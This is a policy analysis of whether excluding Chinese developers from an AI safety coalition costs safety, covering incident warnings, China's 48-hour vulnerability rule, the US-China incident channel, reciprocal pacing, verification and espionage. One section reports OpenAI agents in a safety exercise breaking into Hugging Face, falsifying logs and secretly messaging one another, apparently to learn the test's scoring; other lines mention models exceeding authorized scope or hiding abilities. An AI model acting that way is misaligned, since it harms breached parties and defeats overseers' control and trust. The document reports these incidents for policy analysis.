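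Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting, according to Asia Society. They also worked with Anthropic to build classifiers that catch dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are receiving the method through the Forum. DeepSeek could use such classifiers on its own service, though not on copies of its models that other people run. The Forum's members have little to gain from a Chinese chatbot with weaker nuclear safeguards, so excluding DeepSeek here has a real drawback, unless the method itself reveals something secret.

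An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. It also encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. American companies could not share classified results with Alibaba even if it were a member of the Forum.

The value of the rest is hard to judge because outsiders cannot see how many warnings members exchange, how quickly they send them or what recipients do with them. The Forum's members also cooperate against distillation, which gives them a reason to keep some exchanges from companies they suspect of it. A Chinese member could receive warnings about biological misuse and still be excluded from exchanges about distillation.

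### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. VOA, citing Reuters, says that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published fuller reports on August 26. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

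Chinese developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, so they had an immediate interest in whether the intruders had altered any files or taken any access keys. If so, they would have needed to replace the keys and compare the public files with their own originals. Hugging Face was the right source for this information and could give it to its users without anyone joining a coalition.

A Chinese host, such as a company that runs Qwen for customers, would have wanted to know how to recognise the agents' activity in its records, in case they had reached its servers too. A Chinese developer testing its own agents needed to know that supposedly isolated agents had found ways to communicate and reach outside systems, so it could check its own test environment. Only OpenAI and its investigators could properly explain how the agents had done this.

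Forum membership would not have helped anyone before July 20, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the incident. After that, a member might have received a private explanation up to 37 days before the public reports, though the lead would have been shorter for anything OpenAI disclosed in between. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI gave the other members such an explanation. Hugging Face, the victim, was not one of the Forum's six members either, so the Forum's membership also had a gap unrelated to China.

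If the agents had broken into a Chinese site, the delay could have been more dangerous. Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to an American company and suspected the American government. For the first nine days, the American government could not have explained the attack, because nobody knew what had happened. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who warned that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate.

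### Huawei's suspension and Microsoft's restrictions

Security professionals have shared warnings with Chinese companies for decades, but US export controls have disrupted some of these arrangements. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is an international association whose members help one another respond to computer attacks. It suspended Huawei in September 2019, four months after the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. FIRST is based in the United States and concluded that American export rules required the suspension.

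Huawei's security team lost access to the members' private exchanges. Other members lost a convenient way to reach the people who could fix Huawei's equipment, which remained in telephone networks around the world. They could still contact Huawei directly and read its public security notices, which limited the harm. Zhipu is on the same list as Huawei, so an American coalition that admitted it could face the same legal problem. The Commerce Department's later exception for standards work does not cover private warnings.

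In the second episode, the organiser, Microsoft, acted on its own judgement. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft products shortly before fixes come out, so they can protect their customers from the first day. In July 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. The attacks began after Microsoft had briefed the program's members and just before it released its first fixes.

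The timing led to suspicion that a member had leaked the details, but it does not prove a leak. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves, and a researcher had demonstrated a SharePoint attack at a hacking contest in May. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had stopped giving some Chinese members sample code that demonstrates a flaw. Those members would instead receive a general written description at the same time as the public fix. The restriction applied to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government.

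Microsoft thus kept the Chinese companies in the program but removed most of the value of membership, since an early warning matters most before a fix exists. The change probably made those companies' customers slightly less safe in the first days after a fix. It also gives a safety coalition a less drastic model than FIRST's, in which the coalition can decide separately how much detail each member receives and when.

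### China's 48-hour rule

The law behind Microsoft's decision is China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 1, 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in a product it supplies must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if no fix exists. *Sleight of Hand* (Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, Atlantic Council, 2023) traces how these reports reach other organisations, including part of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency.

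If a coalition warned Alibaba about a flaw in software that Alibaba also ships to its customers, Alibaba would have to tell the ministry within two days, so even trustworthy engineers there could not promise to keep the warning confidential. Researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so the ministry could have the details for 88 days while other users remained exposed.

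The regulations also forbid anyone to pass unpublished vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals, apart from the supplier of the affected product. An Alibaba engineer who found a flaw in a Google product could tell Google, but not the other members of a coalition. Those members would therefore take on the risk of sharing with Alibaba without getting the same kind of information in return.

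In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a lot of software, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. Chinese companies therefore cannot safely assume that officials will overlook a late report.

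It is less clear whether the regulations cover jailbreaks. They deal with hardware and software products, so they plainly apply to a flaw in the program that runs Qwen, but they may not apply to a prompting technique that bypasses the refusal training of another developer's model. A coalition could ask Chinese officials for a written answer before sharing any jailbreaks.

Vulnerabilities are the hardest information to share because the recipient needs the same details as an attacker. By contrast, a useful report that an agent escaped from a test can describe the failure without telling anyone how to break into a particular company. The danger from sharing a vulnerability mostly passes once users have installed a fix, so members could then send the report to Chinese companies, which would learn from it but miss the early warning.

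### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Governments have begun to build a channel that does not depend on any company's membership. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the Geneva talks of May 2024 had no successor for more than two years. Asia Society attributes the lapse mainly to staffing, because diplomats and national security officials ran the talks rather than institutions that could test models or had authority over them.

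The two governments described the new effort differently from the start. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government did not issue a matching statement at the time.

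On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

The agreement came a few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on September 25, announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits (with the next exchange by November) and a communication channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry announced both the next day. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence" and says that both leaders agreed to the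 term, while the Chinese text calls it AI.

Neither account explains the channel's purpose in detail. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the American text does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. Without a definition, a government could stay silent about almost anything and still claim to have kept the agreement.

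American officials also set limits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters the United States was well ahead and he was "not looking to open it up". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. These statements rule out joint research more clearly than they rule out warnings, since a developer can report that an agent has escaped without revealing how it was trained.

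On November 10, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control. He also described a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, though VOA noted that he did not say in his prepared remarks whether it was operational.

The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 settled little in public. China's account promised greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published its own, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent also described an understanding about human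 control of military decisions, which VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says appeared in no written statement.

As of late November 2026, the channel is not known to be operating. Published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting include no definition of an incident, name no offices at either end and mention no messages sent. The governments could have settled these details privately, but a company that discovered a runaway agent would have no public instructions for using the channel.

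### What firms are not obliged to report

Even with a working channel, each government can share only what it knows. No US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Delo. Some states have passed such laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord commits its signatories to finding and fixing safety problems, but does not require them to notify a regulator or set a deadline. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a working group, is developing ways for companies to report incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator.

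Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. The governments could then agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents. He thought one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. By that standard, the Hugging Face intrusion could have called for a notice to China, even though one American company's agents had broken into another.

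China has more power over its companies but has not solved the problem either. Its rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents quickly. A model that hid its abilities during a private test might not damage any network, so the rules might not require its developer to report it. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight as divided among several agencies, while many of the best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records.

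Governments could find some incidents themselves, but this takes money and staff. Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's annual budget at only $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. Even with a larger budget, neither body could watch every laboratory's internal tests, so a state channel will still depend on companies volunteering information. Forum members, by contrast, can tell one another things that no government knows, but they have no duty to report them to Beijing or, in most cases, to Washington.

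### What a state channel could replace

The state channel is better than an industry coalition for preventing a misunderstanding after an AI system crosses a border. If an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital, a message from OpenAI to Alibaba would do little to reassure Beijing. Washington might do much more by sending an official message naming the source, stating whether the attack was continuing and offering technical help. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on cases of serious physical or economic harm like this one. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

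Governments could also pass on warnings about criminals and general findings about dangerous capabilities. The Chinese government could warn every Chinese developer at once, including those that would never join a Western coalition. But a warning from an American company would have to go through the US government and then the Chinese government before reaching an engineer at DeepSeek. A gang using stolen accounts may have moved on by then. The delay would matter less for slower problems, such as a newly discovered weakness in a common test for biological risks.

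An official channel between the US and Chinese governments could not replace private exchanges about vulnerabilities. Under the 48-hour rule, a warning to a Chinese company may reach the Chinese state within two days, but a warning sent through the official channel would reach it immediately. The US government would be unlikely to use that channel to share details of an unfixed flaw in widely used American software, whatever the two leaders had agreed.

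A state channel can also close when relations worsen. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but have made little use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Triolo thinks an AI incident channel could still be useful in tense periods if each side protects the sensitive information it receives.

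Researchers can give some warnings without going through a coalition or a government. An American researcher who finds a flaw in Alibaba's software can write to Alibaba's security team, just as the Alibaba engineer wrote to the maintainers of Log4j. The Chinese ministry would still learn of the flaw within two days, but the researcher has no better option, because only Alibaba can repair its product.

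## Restraint that depends on the other side's restraint

A developer can warn a competitor about a new jailbreak without falling behind, but holding back a model gives the competitor time to catch up. Under reciprocal restraint, each side limits development or release on the condition that the other does too. American politicians and executives often cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down, so a promise by Chinese developers to slow down too could be more valuable to a safety coalition than any shared test or warning. By excluding them, the coalition loses that promise only if they could make it and someone could verify it.

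### How long the members can afford to wait

Suppose a coalition's members are L months ahead of an outsider and pause for P months. The outsider keeps working, though perhaps more slowly, because it learns partly from the members' models and published methods, and a pause gives it less to copy. If s is the share by which it slows for this reason, then:

remaining lead = L − P(1 − s)

If the members start four months ahead and the outsider does not slow (s = 0), a 1.5-month delay cuts their lead to 2.5 months, and a six-month pause puts the outsider two months ahead. If the outsider slows by half (s = 0.5), the six-month pause leaves the members one month ahead. If the outsider matches the pause, the members keep their four-month lead.

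Nobody knows the value of s, and it probably changes during a pause. An outsider four months behind can still study four months of the members' work, so it may hardly slow at first. It would slow more as it caught up and had to work out the next steps itself. Setting s to zero is therefore safer for predicting how fast an outsider catches up than how far it pulls ahead.

The formula treats a month of Chinese work as equal to a month of American work, although Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and so less computing power. P also has to measure the progress a developer gives up, which can be less than the time that passes. A developer that works at half speed for six months, for example, gives up three months of progress.

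Members would probably want to keep some of their lead. If they insist on staying R months ahead, they can pause for at most (L − R)/(1 − s) months. With a lead of four months and a reserve of two, that is two months if the outsider does not slow and four if it slows by half. If the outsider pauses for as long as they do, the limit disappears, provided that the members believe it is pausing.

### How large the lead is

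Estimates of L differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Its index combines many benchmarks, so the figure describes general ability. AISI's mid-2026 estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber skills and compares open-weight models with the best closed ones.

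Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States was ahead "by a lot" (Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*), a claim too vague to put into the formula.

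Comparisons of released models can miss models that companies haven't released. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, so the public couldn't see how far ahead the company was during that time. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

The table applies the formula to three possible leads, assuming the outsider does not slow down. A negative number means the outsider has moved ahead.

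| Lead before the pause | After 1.5 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (the low end of AISI's range) | 2.5 | −2 | −8 |
| 7 months (the high end of AISI's range and Epoch AI's average) | 5.5 | 1 | −5 |
| 12 months (the high end of Amodei's range) | 10.5 | 6 | 0 |

A six-week delay would not erase any of the three leads. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer. But unless Chinese developers slowed too, a one-year delay would erase even a 12-month lead, and a two-year delay would put them a year ahead.

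In a February 2025 interview, Amodei proposed using export controls to hold a two-year lead over China and devoting part of that time to safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. In November 2026, he estimated that the lead was at most one year.

### The dispute over pacing

People who want to slow AI development without stopping it often call this "pacing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction, which could be one country or many, build AI above a specified level of capability. Shortly before it was published, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

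Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He did not insist on this order, and he acknowledged that some steps might be much harder than others.

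Anthropic's CEO said that global pacing of AI development "will require cooperation with China", but he also supported measures to keep China behind, warning that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He wanted to keep restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He also called for stronger protection against model theft and unauthorized distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

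In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also urged the US government to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

The Chinese response focused on the second half. A China Daily editorial compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing its guest list, and said that "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the editorial accused the companies of wanting to slow China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Global Times, another state-run newspaper,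 called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

The complaint has some merit, even though state media have an obvious interest in making American companies look self-serving. A matched pause would preserve a four-month lead, which is good for the members but requires Chinese developers to agree to stay behind. Under Amodei's plan, they would do so while the United States continued to deny them chips. They would still benefit from a lower risk of disaster, but Beijing would have to care a great deal about that risk to accept these terms.

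Some evidence suggests that Beijing does take the risk seriously. TC260's framework, published two days after the September essay, warned that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build more capable AI. Amodei had given this as a main reason to slow down. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* also quotes a more conciliatory line from China Daily, calling for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

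President Trump refused to slow AI development at all. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on September 13, according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He accepted that authorities could put guardrails on AI systems, but said people were exaggerating the risks. While Washington holds this position, Beijing has no American restraint to match. Trump's argument is strongest against a long pause that China ignores, but weak against one that China matches, because the American lead would remain intact.

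Researchers have discussed the possibility more openly. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026, and they discussed possible international efforts to slow the development of more powerful systems. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia.

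Concordia does not train frontier models and cannot make commitments on behalf of developers that do. Each side can learn from its visits what the other might accept, which is useful before a negotiation. The visits also show that Chinese safety researchers can have this conversation with American developers without any Chinese company joining a coalition.

### Delays that did not wait for China

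American developers have already held back without a Chinese promise to do the same. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on August 18, in part of the training of its latest models. It also describes a hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run until August 28. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

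On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when it acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay will set Anthropic back by somewhat less than six weeks.

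The earlier delay to Mythos probably reduced the lead more. Amodei wrote in October that holding the model back had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter. Four months is equal to the low end of AISI's range for the lead. However, a developer can still use a model for research while withholding it from the public.

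The nearest competitors in these cases were American. Amodei noted that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that pauses alone will usually fall behind an American rival before a Chinese one. Chinese restraint becomes decisive only if American developers first agree to slow down together.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that companies can act responsibly without an agreement. He told them to slow down if their unreleased models are frightening enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also pointed to their legal liability if a product enables a damaging cyberattack (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The delays partly support him, but a company acting alone restrains itself too little, as in the five-firm example. Reciprocity could add only the restraint beyond what each company would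 choose alone.

How much restraint the latest delay involves is hard to tell. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Its share prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, before the essay presented it as a safety measure. The newsletter's author still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check future delays if Anthropic let them see its training schedule.

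A pause also gives up more progress when development is faster. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a complete six-week stop would give up about as much progress as a three-month stop would have the year before.

Amodei also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to build the next one (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). If each wait set a developer back two months, two waits would use up a four-month lead. The actual setback would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the rule that exempts safety research.

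### Who in China could make a promise

A single Chinese developer could not promise much. If Moonshot paused, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu could take its customers, and China as a whole would hardly slow down. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far larger than most current ones. A company with such plans would need assurance about its competitors in China as well as in the United States.

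The Chinese government could give that assurance, because it can impose the same rule on every developer in the country. It has discussed limits with them. In mid-2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings about restricting foreign access to Chinese models, including models not yet released. Three people told Reuters that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu attended, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*. Officials also talked about making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence. Delo separately reports that the internet regulator and the state planning agency sent representatives to laboratories to discuss limiting releases of the most advanced models.

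A formal draft followed in the autumn that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The controls would cover core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Important data is data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or the public. A commerce ministry spokesperson gave safety reasons, including misuse by non-state actors and the need to keep AI under human control.

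These measures would do little to slow Chinese development. A rule that kept a model inside China could protect people elsewhere from its misuse, but the developer could continue its research, and the American lead would shrink as fast as before. The draft also exempts open-source technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for other open-source exports, so it might not even stop the release of weights. The draft does show that Chinese regulators are willing to set a capability threshold, which a limit on training would also need, and to impose duties on any developer that crosses it.

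If only the Chinese government can promise restraint on China's side, keeping Chinese companies out of the Frontier Model Forum gives up little reciprocal restraint. The companies could help by telling officials which limits are practical, but they can do that within China. Excluding the Chinese government from talks about the pace of AI development would be a greater loss.

The American companies have a similar problem. Amodei acknowledges that some ways of coordinating the pace of development are legally difficult and need government support, which Trump has refused to give. So in late 2026, neither country's companies could offer the other side a national slowdown. That could change. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern have made safety legislation more likely. A legal limit on American developers would give Washington something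 to offer Beijing, and Washington would then lose more by not negotiating.

### The understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi have apparently agreed on one mutual limit, although it concerns the use of AI and not its development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the two had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He said no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

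No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, so it is unclear which operations count as major or what a person must do to be "involved". An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds might count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with humans. He added that there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

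In November 2024, the White House published a statement that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The new understanding is weak evidence that the two countries could agree to slow AI development. Each government already has reasons to keep commanders in charge, so the promise may not require either to give up much. Bessent said competition for AI supremacy would continue and American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The agreement does show that the two leaders can discuss a limit on AI without involving any company.

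### What verification would have to show

How hard a promise is to check depends on what it covers. Anyone can see whether Moonshot has published a model's weights. To check a pause in training, inspectors would have to know where the country's large clusters of advanced chips are, what they are being used for, and whether there are others it has not declared. They would also need a definition that separates the forbidden training from ordinary business, such as running existing models for customers. Even then, researchers could keep improving their methods through small experiments.

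Inspectors would have to catch serious violations quickly, though they could miss some others. Suppose the members are four months ahead, both sides promise a six-month pause, and the outsider secretly keeps working. If nobody notices, the outsider is two months ahead when the pause ends. If inspectors discover the violation after two months and the members resume work at once, the members are still two months ahead. A larger lead therefore gives inspectors more time to discover a violation.

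China has no such margin. If American developers secretly worked through the first two months of a pause, their lead would grow from four months to six. The Chinese government would therefore have good reason to demand inspections of American companies, and the US government would have to accept them.

Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the main way to verify a promise to slow down. They could see training plans and internal results that outsiders cannot. But CNA notes that China, which relies on regulation and outside testing, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside its companies. A test of a finished model shows what it can do, but comes too late to verify a promise not to train it.

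Hardware might reduce the need to trust a company's staff. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine AI chips fitted with an additional processor that would let others verify what the chip has done and will do. Both countries would have to trust the design. They could review an existing design, develop a new one together, or each make their own security processor and require the two processors' outputs to match. The device could lock if the outputs differed, so neither country would have to trust the other's processor.

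The countries would then need to oversee production, with representatives in the factories and a separate party testing the processors. They would also need a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. The register would have to include older chips without the extra processor, because a country could otherwise stockpile them and train a model in secret.

Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart or closely testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If somebody had compromised 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The chance would be above 99% for 5,000 compromised devices, but only 0.1% for a single one. Secretly training a powerful model takes many chips, so sampling is well suited to detecting it. Copying a finished model out of the system may require tampering with only one device, which sampling would almost certainly miss. The proposal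 includes other safeguards, such as tamper-proof enclosures and searches by national intelligence agencies.

Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could expand fairly quickly once governments wanted it, but that high confidence would take longer. An agreement reached in 2027 would still have to deal with all the chips companies had already installed. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese data centres and chip factories, which a company's membership of the Frontier Model Forum would not provide.

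### Chip controls as a substitute for agreement

Export controls give the United States a way to slow Chinese developers without their consent. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic credits innovation and American export controls for the democracies' lead in computing power. It would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

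The formula leaves out the effect of chip controls. Suppose they cut the pace of Chinese developers to three-quarters of the American pace. During a six-month American pause, Chinese developers would then gain 4.5 months instead of six, turning a four-month American lead into a deficit of half a month. Without a pause, the lead would grow by three months a year.

The gap that AISI measured in cyber skills was shorter in mid-2026 than for most of 2025, so the evidence does not show a lead growing in this way. The success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 does not prove that American restrictions have failed, although China Daily cites it as proof. The gap might have closed faster without the restrictions, and Chinese developers may have made up for scarce chips by distilling American models. Still, a coalition could not safely plan a long pause on the assumption that chip controls would protect its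 lead.

The controls also have gaps. China can buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a licence, and Chinese companies have rented more advanced chips in foreign data centres. On November 16, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict that access. Amodei and OpenAI support three bills that would track chips sold abroad more closely, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

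Washington can impose chip controls now, without the trust in Beijing that an agreement would require. But the controls do not make Chinese developers more careful with the models they can still train, and a company short of chips might even use less of its computing power for safety tests. The controls also do not slow American developers, so while the controls can protect time for safety work, they do not ensure that anyone uses it.

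The two approaches can also interfere with each other. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply of chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. As Chinese developers rely more on domestic chips, American suppliers can track or limit less of what they use, and any future verification would depend more on access to Chinese factories. A law requiring closer tracking of American chips would help both approaches, since inspectors checking a pause would need the same records as officials enforcing an export ban.

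## How much membership would add to espionage and theft

Chip controls protect an American lead only if Chinese developers cannot take the results of American work by other means. A leading argument for excluding them from a safety coalition is the fear that they would use membership to do so. But this risk counts against membership only to the extent that joining would let them take more than they already could from outside.

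### Four routes to protected knowledge

A rival can obtain protected knowledge in four ways. An insider with access to confidential files, such as an employee, can copy and take them. An intruder can break into the company's computers. A customer can distil a model without its owner's permission. When two companies work together, someone can reveal too much in a meeting or make a contact who proves useful later.

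Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, distinguished long-established methods of theft and espionage from newer ones unique to AI, such as distillation. An insider or intruder might take chip designs, training code or a model's weights. Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities but does not reveal a company's security arrangements or its plans for the next model.

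Insiders, intruders and distillation threaten American developers whether or not a Chinese firm belongs to their coalition. The only new route for espionage and theft that membership opens is joint work, though a rival could also use contacts made through that work to recruit an insider or choose whom to attack.

Few intrusions into AI developers' systems are publicly known. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details from employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that intrusions are rare, because skilled intruders may leave little trace and companies may not disclose what they lost.

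### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider case is Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models. Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

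In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria found insufficient evidence of this and threw out the espionage counts, but upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

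Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's order, which concerned what Ding knew or intended while copying the files. He applied to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government only in late 2023, months after he had finished copying, which helps to explain the ruling.

Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought this understated how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The following month, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

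The case proves that one employee could take a great deal of valuable knowledge from a leading AI company. It does not establish that the Chinese state sent him, or that an established developer such as Alibaba or DeepSeek used what he took. No safety coalition played a part. Ding had finished copying the files from Google's network before the Frontier Model Forum existed.

### Accusations of distillation

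OpenAI first suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have trained a model on its data without permission. In a memo to the House select committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI linked the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees in the memo, The News reported.

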